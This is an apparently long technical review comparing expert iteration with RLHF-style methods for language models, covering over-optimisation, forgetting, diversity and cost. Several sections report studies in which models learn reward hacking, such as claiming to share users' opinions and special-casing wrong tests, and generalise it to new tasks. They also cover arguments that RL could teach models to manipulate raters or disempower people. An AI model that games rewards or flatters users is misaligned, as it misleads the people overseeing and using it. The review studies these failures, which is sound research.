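Equal tuning budgets don't make a comparison fair if the search leaves out an important setting, such as PPO's λ in the study by Spangher and colleagues. Studies of GRPO that fix the learning rate while changing the number of updates per batch have a similar problem, given the relationship Song and colleagues found.

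### Which conflicts can these factors explain?

| Conflicting results | Likely reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PPO beats expert iteration in Dubois and colleagues but loses in Mukobi and colleagues | One round against new answers at every step, and PPO that was hard to tune | Largely explained |
| PPO beats expert iteration in Dubois and colleagues but loses in Ahmadian and colleagues | PPO's λ and the number of rounds | Largely explained |
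| GRPO leads clearly in Chaudhry but barely beats RAFT++ in Xiong and colleagues | Fresh answers and far more problems | Plausible but untested |
| Training on failures works in Zhu and colleagues, but all-wrong prompts hurt in Xiong and colleagues | How often the model finds a correct answer | Plausible but untested |
| Clipping matters in Xiong and colleagues but not in Ahmadian and colleagues | Updates per batch or the type of reward, since both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | Unexplained |
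| Training on failures scores zero on Countdown in Samineni and colleagues but works on MATH in Zhu and colleagues | The starting model's ability and the rule that skips all-wrong prompts | Partly explained |
| Expert iteration keeps up with PPO in Havrilla and colleagues but falls far behind in Zhao and colleagues | Model size or PPO settings | Unexplained |

The last pair is the hardest to explain. In both studies, PPO had the advantage of learning from fresh answers and rejected ones, but it was clearly ahead only in the study with small models. PPO may have been poorly tuned in the other study, or large models may benefit less from fresh answers because they already solve more problems. Running both recipes on the same series of model sizes would distinguish these explanations.

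Some conflicts occur within a single study. When Havrilla and colleagues started from models without SFT, expert iteration beat PPO easily on SVAMP but not on GSM8K. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, best-of-n cloning nearly matched REINFORCE with a baseline on summaries but lost clearly on dialogue. Tajwar and colleagues' account would explain this if good summaries were common in the starting model's output and good dialogue answers were rare, but Spangher and colleagues did not measure that. In experiments on Countdown by Samineni and colleagues, training on successes alone beat GRPO with the smaller model but lost badly with the larger one. None of the factors here predicts this reversal, which may be partly chance because the runs were not repeated.

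## Does expert iteration exploit a flawed reward less than RL does?

A single round of expert iteration can exploit a flawed reward less than a long RL run can, mainly because it raises the reward less. There is little evidence that it does less harm when both methods reach the same reward-model score, and repeated rounds remove most of its advantage.

A reward is flawed if its scores differ in any way from what people want. Training on such a reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, such as by agreeing with whatever the user believes. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

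### How true reward rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation in detail would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

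Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the average true reward R, which they set to zero for the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually outweighs it. The values of both constants differ between the two methods. The formulas summarise measurements and don't follow from a theory, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

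This example uses invented constants, with α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 for RL, and β = 0.2 for both. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats, so d is 1.35 and the true reward is 1.35 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.35), or 0.99. At the same distance, RL's true reward is 1.35 × (0.6 − 0.2 × log 1.35), or 0.73.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 (n = 16) | 0.73 |
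| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.04 |
| 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 (n ≈ 60,000) | 1.17 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | Needs far too many samples | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10.0 | Needs far too many samples | 1.39 |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and RL at 54.6. In the real experiments too, RL had to move further from the starting policy both to improve and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the score or the true reward, so RL's larger divergence doesn't show that it is safer per nat or that it is wasteful.

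The small reward model's own score is a better basis for comparing the two methods, because both try to raise it. When plotted against that score, the methods' true rewards looked much more alike. RL had the larger gap between score and true reward at first, but it later reached a higher peak true reward than best-of-n. This is evidence against the idea that RL inherently exploits a flawed reward more than selection does.

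One question in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. However, results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely. Among 30,000 answers, the small reward model's highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

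Simple random errors in the score can't explain why true reward eventually falls. Suppose the score is the sum of true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true reward then rises by half as much as the score, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

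Most versions of expert iteration lack the KL penalty used in RLHF, but in these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

### From best-of-n to a model trained on its outputs

A model that copied best-of-n perfectly would earn the same true reward. Ideal rounds also compound, as noted earlier, so the best-of-n formula gives a rough picture of repeated expert iteration. With the same invented constants, rounds of best-of-16 would give:

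| Rounds | Equivalent to | KL divergence, at most | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 0.99 |
| 2 | Best-of-256 | 4.55 nats | 1.22 |
| 3 | Best-of-4,096 | 7.32 nats | 1.24 |
| 4 | Best-of-65,536 | 10.09 nats | 1.16 |
| 5 | Best-of-1,048,576 | 12.86 nats | 1.01 |

In this example the third round adds almost nothing, and after the fifth the model is hardly better than it was after the first. The reward model's score would rise in every round, so a developer watching only the score would see no reason to stop.

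The shape of this curve should carry over to real training better than the position of its peak. Fine-tuning copies the selection imperfectly, which usually means less optimisation per round. But it can also spread a fault, because the trained model applies what the selected answers have in common to new prompts, without the scoring that best-of-n sampling gives every answer before returning it. If the selected answers tend to flatter the user, the model may start flattering users on topics the training prompts didn't cover. The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence doesn't apply to the trained model, so developers have to measure the model's divergence directly.

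Ahmadian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that over-optimisation in iterative fine-tuning methods such as RAFT still needed a dedicated study. The AlpacaFarm project had already seen it in a single round of expert iteration, where increasing n, the number of responses sampled per prompt, eventually lowered the win rate. That experiment didn't vary the number of rounds.

### The same pattern without RL

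Several later studies found over-optimisation in methods that involve no RL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also fit these methods' win rates as a function of KL divergence, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

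Over-optimisation can happen without training the language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested plain best-of-n selection with reward models trained on another model's labels. True reward could fall as n grew even with noise-free labels, and noise made the problem worse. In some cases true reward fell from the start, so any selection did harm. Soft best-of-n, the randomised rule described earlier, kept true reward almost level after its peak with a well-chosen setting.

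Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference model, using M comparisons, can gain at most

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

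where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, so moving further than 7.6 nats can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful distance to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain by only 14%.

The proof covers any rule that chooses answers based on the comparisons, so within this model RLHF and expert iteration have the same limit. It doesn't show how close either method gets to that limit or how much true reward either loses by optimizing too far. Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the reference model's answers by their scores.

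### Why expert iteration might be safer

The main argument for expert iteration is that it can only reinforce what the model already does. An ideal round of best-of-16 can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 16. If 1 in 10,000 samples exploits the reward in a particular way, one round can raise that to at most 1 in 625. RL is equally likely to find the same exploit at first, but it reinforces it immediately, so later batches contain it more often and RL reinforces it again, possibly hundreds of times in one run.

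Expert iteration also gives every selected answer the same weight, even one that a bug in the reward has scored far too high. In RLOO, such an answer can dominate the update.

A threshold limits the pressure further. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, 1% exploit a bug in the checker, and the checker accepts only these two groups. Ideal fine-tuning on the accepted answers gives about 95% correct answers and 5% exploits, and further rounds leave this ratio unchanged. RL without a KL penalty need not preserve it, as noted earlier. If the exploit is a single trick that works on many prompts, RL may learn it more easily than the correct answers. But real fine-tuning also shares parameters across prompts, so repeated rounds of expert iteration can drift towards the trick too.

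Finally, expert iteration collects the selected answers into a dataset before training the model on them. *RAFT* presents this as a way to mitigate reward hacking, since developers can monitor the filtered samples. Between rounds, they can also collect new human comparisons and update the reward model. For RL, Gao and colleagues estimate that if k successive reward models each guide an equal share of the distance d, true reward rises by an extra β × d × log k. With β = 0.2, d = 2.5 and k = 4, the extra reward is 0.69. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Developers can retrain the reward model during RLHF too, so the benefit comes from the new human data rather than from expert iteration itself.

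### Why the protection is limited

Neither method corrects the reward model's mistakes. Expert iteration is safer only to the extent that it selects less strongly for high reward, which also limits how much it can improve the language model.

Repeated rounds remove the limit. Suppose the exploit that appears once in 10,000 draws always gets the highest score. Four ideal rounds of best-of-16 would raise its share to 0.16%, 2.5%, 34% and 99.9% in turn. After the first round, the exploit would still be rare enough to look harmless. Real fine-tuning would take longer, but the exploit's share would grow in the same pattern.

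Inspection can miss faults. A developer who reads 200 of 20,000 selected answers has an 87% chance of encountering at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the answers, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. Many faults are also hard to recognise because they survive selection by looking good to the people whose judgements trained the reward model.

### Does the RL step add a danger of its own?

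Some alignment researchers think imitation and RL differ in more than the amount of selection. A pretrained model predicts text, so its outputs reflect how people write. On this view, the outputs of a model that imitates demonstrations still largely reflect how people write, whereas RL selects outputs for their consequences. A sufficiently capable model trained with RL might therefore learn to manipulate its raters, or even to disempower people, if that led to a high reward.

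Others reply that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the changes in behaviour that critics blame on RLHF. They also argue that imitating a model's highest-rated answers favours the same goal-directed personas as RL does, because people rate answers from those personas as useful. Even some critics of RLHF expect the RL step to make little difference until developers use much more of it. That caveat matters more now that developers have scaled up RL on mathematics and programming.

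Expert iteration is hard to count as safe under this argument. The case for imitation is strongest when people wrote the examples. In expert iteration, the model generates the examples and they are selected by reward, so the first update can have the same expected direction as a policy-gradient step. A developer who gives up RL but runs many rounds of best-of-n selection against the same score avoids little of the optimization pressure that worries the critics. Running only one round, or accepting any answer above a "good enough" threshold, avoids more of it.

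### Expert iteration on deliberately flawed rewards

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, researchers used expert iteration to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions in which bad behaviour earned the highest reward. One set, for example, rewarded the model for claiming to share the user's opinions. The model could reason in a private scratchpad, which the reward ignored. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers selected the highest-scoring of five answers and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from each set.

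The trained model hacked the reward 2.6 times as often on four other sets of questions, which offered more serious opportunities to cheat. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task involving an email assistant to 19 points on one that involved choosing between pieces of code. In its scratchpads, the model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated. This kind of reasoning is useful for hacking many different rewards.

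The experiment shows that selection and imitation are enough to teach reward hacking that spreads to new tasks. It doesn't show how likely this is in ordinary training, since hacking raised the reward on every training prompt. Fifteen rounds is also a lot of selection. If the model had copied the selected answers perfectly, the process would have amounted to picking the best of about 30 billion answers, although fine-tuning on 400 examples per round falls far short of that. These results can't show whether RL would have done worse, and the researchers suggested repeating the experiment with PPO.

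Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless reward hacks in low-stakes tasks, without any reward optimisation. The models went on to hack rewards in new situations, and some showed other kinds of misaligned behaviour. If hacked answers get through expert iteration's filter, they act as demonstrations of the same sort.

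### When every selected answer is honest

A perfect filter might seem to solve the problem. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this on programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack. Azarbal and colleagues used a procedure with three steps:

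1. Ask GPT-4o-mini for solutions with a system prompt that encourages it to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them.
2. Remove all the hacks.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining solutions with the system prompt deleted.

With the encouraging prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and filtered them with a language model judge. They then searched the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. But after training on these examples, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

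The likely cause is the reasoning before the solutions. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. Training without the encouraging prompt taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and on new problems that reasoning sometimes ended in a hack.

When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during training, the same kind of filtered data reduced hacking. This is closer to ordinary expert iteration, which samples and trains with the same prompt. The findings therefore suggest that changing the prompt between sampling and training is risky, not that filtering fails in general. Some recipes do change the prompt. For questions the model got wrong, STaR includes the right answer in the prompt while the model writes its reasoning, then removes it for training.

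Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the prompt that encouraged hacking increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why leading models hack rewards today.

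Developers who rely on inspection have reason to read the reasoning as well as the final answer, but even that may not be enough, because many of the reasoning texts looked innocent. When one of the researchers read ten at random, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline, and seven seemed fine.

RL that rewards only the final answer can reinforce bad reasoning in the same way. In later work, Azarbal and others used RL with the prompt change reversed. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers paired with a prompt that is more tolerant of it. This is meant to teach good behaviour that persists even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

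### Recent comparisons with RL

We found no 2026 experiment that trains models on the same flawed reward with both RLHF and expert iteration. The closest is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares RL with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In several settings, hacks were more common among the RL answers that earned more reward than those from supervised fine-tuning than among RL answers overall. When the reward for chart questions depended only on the answer's format, reward rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

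These results show that RL's extra reward can come largely from hacking. But supervised fine-tuning counts as expert iteration only if the flawed reward selected its examples. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model may hack less only because its data came from a better source, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two optimisers.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar failures from expert iteration and RL. It tested language models in simple grid worlds designed to reveal unsafe behaviour, and RL didn't correct the models' failures. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safe one. Expert iteration would probably have the same difficulty, since it can select a safe strategy only if the model has already tried it and the reward ranks it above the alternatives.

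## Which method keeps more of the original model's knowledge and variety?

Expert iteration that keeps sampling new answers seems to preserve a model's other abilities almost as well as RL does. A single round of training on a fixed set of answers can badly damage those abilities, even though the model wrote the answers itself. Both methods can also make answers less varied, but there is too little direct evidence to tell which reduces variety more when answer quality is equal.

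### Forgetting after RL and after fine-tuning

Training on one task often makes a model worse at others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or an "alignment tax" when preference training causes it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting by how far its scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. A model that learns less may also forget less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached.

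With GRPO, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, higher accuracy came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions produced a similar trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But the SFT examples came from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry), while expert iteration trains a model on its own answers, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about expert iteration.

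Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested a closer equivalent, a single round of expert iteration that they call Self-SFT. The starting model gives five answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the correct ones for two passes. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the tasks a model had not trained on, which also included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows this fall in percentage points for the two smallest models.

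| Model and training task | One round of expert iteration | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

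In three of the six rows, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than after training on those of a much larger model. The learning rate probably contributed, since the two models in those rows used a rate of 10⁻⁴, 20 times the rate for the larger models. At 10⁻⁵, one round of expert iteration caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes over the data.

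Forgetting can also make a model worse at conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the 70B model's Countdown answers. After GRPO on Countdown, it was 42.0%.

### Fresh answers without RL

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on new answers from the current model and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors on the chemistry task. One of their methods, 1–0 REINFORCE, gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, so it learns only from correct ones. It is expert iteration with a new batch of answers for every update or two. Another method, SimPO, is a relative of DPO that also learns from wrong answers, but it trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers.

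| | Learns from wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the current model | GRPO: little forgetting | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting |
| Fixed answers from other models | SimPO: more forgetting | SFT: more forgetting |

Discarding wrong answers therefore made little difference to forgetting. This contradicts another research group's claim that RL's advantage comes from its use of negative examples. However, the test covered only one task and one model.

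Chen and colleagues tested a less frequent refresh, which is closer to how developers usually run expert iteration. Their Iterative-SFT draws new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and fine-tunes on the correct ones. They trained two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge until accuracy matched that of SFT on the larger model's answers. The models forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO. So, at least in these four tests, several rounds of expert iteration can avoid most of the damage that a single round causes. Chen and colleagues still found that RL prevented forgetting best.

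They also used ordinary SFT to fine-tune a model on the answers generated during GRPO training. This model improved slightly less on the target task than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. The result is relevant to versions of expert iteration that restart from the original model in each round, because these also train an early model on answers from later ones.

RL's KL penalty doesn't explain its advantage. Removing the penalty left GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained their language models without the penalty. GRPO's way of computing weights doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, since plain REINFORCE also forgot little, but this evidence is less convincing because REINFORCE sometimes learned little too. On Countdown, REINFORCE raised the 8-billion-parameter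 Llama model's accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's output distribution on the new task moves from the original model's. They measure this distance by KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models in the same order as in SuperHF's penalty. Developers can calculate it from the new task's prompts alone, without testing every old ability.

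The researchers studied the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in a small image classifier. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. It gave its odd-or-even answer by naming any odd or any even digit, so both 4 and 8 were correct labels for a picture of a 2. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the parameters had changed. In the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71%.

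The best trade-off in this experiment came from SFT with labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to the original. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network answers 4 with probability 50%, 8 with probability 30% and an odd digit with probability 20%. Any even answer counts as correct, so the closest distribution with no errors is 62.5% for 4 and 37.5% for 8. Sampling from the original network and discarding the wrong answers would give the same labels, and this is what an ideal round of expert iteration does. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after RL. It forgot much more when SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, although those labels are equally correct.

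Chen and colleagues didn't isolate why a single round did so much damage in language models. One likely reason is that five sampled answers poorly represent the range of what a model might write, and repeated updates at a high learning rate fit the quirks of those answers. Drawing new samples after each change corrects this, because they reflect the model's current distribution.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the error-free policy closest to the original model. They treat RL as the two alternating steps of expectation-maximisation and assume that each round fits the selected answers almost exactly. These assumptions fit ideal expert iteration better than a policy gradient, which takes one small step at a time and can increasingly favour the likelier of two correct answers, as in the earlier example. The researchers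 acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, tasks and methods. A straight line would therefore explain only about 27% of the variation. When the smaller Qwen model trained on general knowledge, it forgot slightly more after one round of expert iteration than after SFT on the larger model's answers, even though its KL divergence was 3.0 after expert iteration and 9.2 after SFT. The correlation may be weaker partly because it pools tasks with very different scales, since the same model reached a divergence of 896 on Countdown. KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but developers still need to test old abilities directly.

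All these language-model experiments rewarded correct answers. A reward model trained on human preferences can give higher scores to changes in tone, length and content on almost any prompt, so RLHF may cause more forgetting than these results suggest.

### Variety of answers

Selecting for high reward narrows a model's answers even when training works perfectly. If a model copied best-of-16 exactly, 81% of its answers would come from the top-scoring tenth of the original model's output. After a second ideal round, 92% would come from the top hundredth. This removes less variety if the top-scoring answers differ widely from one another, and more if the reward model gives its highest scores to a single style.

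In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, using LLaMA 7B. They measured variety within a prompt by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, but a third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no clear difference.

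They also compared summaries of different posts, to see whether a model wrote the same way regardless of the prompt. PPO was again less varied than SFT, though the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT in wording and meaning, or slightly more varied, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to PPO's. Selection by a reward model therefore doesn't always make a model's outputs more alike across prompts. But the researchers didn't measure best-of-16's variety within a prompt, where PPO lost the most, and they didn't train a model on the selected summaries.

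In this study, a stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety within a prompt. A stronger penalty worked better for Zhao and colleagues, who trained a small model on school mathematics. With a weak penalty, PPO raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. A penalty ten times as strong kept pass@64 stable and gave similar accuracy on a single attempt.

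PPO can also push a model toward its less accurate style. One model in the same study had learned two ways of writing solutions in code. After PPO, it used the less accurate one almost exclusively, and its overall accuracy fell. As noted earlier, expert iteration changed the mix of styles much less but also improved accuracy less, so the comparison doesn't show which method keeps more variety for a given improvement.

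Other direct evidence is mixed. Ahmadian and colleagues found similar variety in individual words after RLOO and RAFT, but Zhu and colleagues found that training only on successes reduced pass@k more than GRPO did.

### Newer measurements

The data used before RL can matter more than the RL stage itself. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through several training paths. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

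| Training path | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruction model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL directly on the base model | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The reasoning model's SFT data came from only two other language models, while the instruction model learned from a wider range of sources. The researchers think this is why the reasoning model lost more variety during SFT. Expert iteration has an even narrower source, the model itself, but it starts from the variety that the model already has, so the 62% loss is not an estimate of how much variety expert iteration would lose.

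Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept the most variety, but they were also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model and 80% for the instruction model. RL also caused some large losses of variety that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, for example, the instruction model's RL stage reduced variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

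Losing variety isn't always bad, since some of the variety consists of different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. The loss is harder to justify for stories or contested moral questions, where many different answers can be good.

Some researchers have changed the RL objective to reduce the loss of variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus to the reward. Its models gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary PPO, both when summarizing text and when following general instructions, so the narrowing under PPO comes partly from what developers choose to reward.

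### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 often gave narrow, repetitive answers, even to open-ended questions. Many blamed RLHF, and the model became a well-known example of the harm done by RL. OpenAI's documentation later showed that the company had trained it with FeedME, the method described earlier that fine-tunes on answers with the highest human rating. Its final training stage was therefore much closer to expert iteration than to RLHF.

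This doesn't prove that imitation caused the problem. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, and that probably very few, if any, came from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, FeedME may have reproduced patterns that came from RL. The models could also have been earlier FeedME models or models fine-tuned only on human-written text.

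RLHF could plausibly reduce a model's variety, because its training loop can amplify a favoured phrase from batch to batch, just as it can amplify a reward exploit. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has no such loop, but repeated expert iteration does.

The ratings may also reduce variety. When people judge every answer on a single scale of quality, training may favour the few kinds of response that do well on that scale and suppress others that are good in different ways. This could happen under FeedME as easily as under RLHF. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train the same base model with each method, using the same ratings and known sources of data, and compare the variety of its answers.

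## What does each method cost, and how do developers combine them?

For the same number of sampled answers, expert iteration usually needs less memory than RLHF and is easier to run, but it may need many more answers to reach the same result. Developers seldom use only one method. Many published recipes from 2023 to 2026 alternate RL with fine-tuning on selected answers, and several use the selected answers mainly to teach one model what another learned through RL.

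### Memory

A model in training takes up far more memory than one that only writes or scores text, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs about 112 GB in training and 14 GB otherwise. If every model involved has that size, the totals are:

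| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| Expert iteration while sampling | None | Policy | 14 GB |
| Expert iteration while scoring | None | Reward | 14 GB |
| Expert iteration while fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB |

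These figures exclude the memory needed for the text and for any extra copy of the policy used to speed up sampling. Expert iteration needs only one model at a time, so it uses much less memory than PPO, but only a little less than GRPO with a verifier, since expert iteration and GRPO both have to train the policy.

The value network accounts for most of PPO's extra memory. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first large reasoning model, gives this as a reason for using GRPO. It adds that predicting the reward from an unfinished answer is inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end.

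### One budget, worked through

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 160,000 in all, and scores them with a reward model. PPO, RLOO and GRPO train on all 160,000 answers, while expert iteration trains on 10,000 if it keeps only the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

With a verifier, the numbers depend on how hard the prompts are. Suppose the model's success rate is 90% on 4,000 prompts, 50% on 3,000, 10% on 2,000 and 1% on 1,000. If these rates stay fixed, the expected numbers are:

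| Method | Answers used, reward model | Answers used, verifier |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| GRPO | 160,000 | 128,600 |
| Expert iteration, every correct answer | Doesn't apply | 85,000 |
| Expert iteration, at most four per prompt | 40,000 | 31,300 |
| Expert iteration, at most one per prompt | 10,000 | 8,800 |

In the last column, GRPO loses about 31,400 answers because they belong to prompts whose 16 answers all get the same mark. Most come from prompts that are too hard, but some come from about 740 easy prompts whose 16 answers are all correct.

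Using fewer answers doesn't always mean training takes less compute. If one unit is the arithmetic needed to run a model once over an answer, then writing an answer takes about one unit, scoring it with a reward model takes another, and training on it takes about three. Expert iteration with a reward model and two training passes over the 10,000 top answers takes 380,000 units. RLOO takes 960,000, including the reference model, and PPO takes 1,440,000 because it also trains the value network.

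With a verifier, expert iteration can instead take more compute than GRPO. Training twice on every correct answer brings expert iteration to about 670,000 units, compared with 546,000 for GRPO without a KL penalty. In Chaudhry's experiment, both methods sampled 19,200 answers on the easy problems, but expert iteration trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million. On the mixed problems, expert iteration had fewer correct answers to repeat, so it trained on 15.9 million tokens, compared with 23.0 million for GRPO.

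Counting arithmetic operations also understates the time sampling takes, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can train on all of the answer's tokens at once. A method that needs more answers may therefore be slower even if it trains on few of them. In the AlpacaFarm comparison, PPO reached its best result with about an eighth as many answers as expert iteration.

### Sampling and training on separate schedules

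Expert iteration finishes sampling each round before training starts, so a developer can spread the sampling over whatever machines are free and pause it at any time. RL has to switch between sampling and training hundreds of times or train on answers from an older policy.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one PPO iteration on Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model took about 330 seconds. Meta's team ran 200 to 400 iterations with a batch size of 512, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. They had split the model's weights across many machines for training, which at first made sampling about 20 times slower. They solved this by gathering the weights on each machine before sampling.

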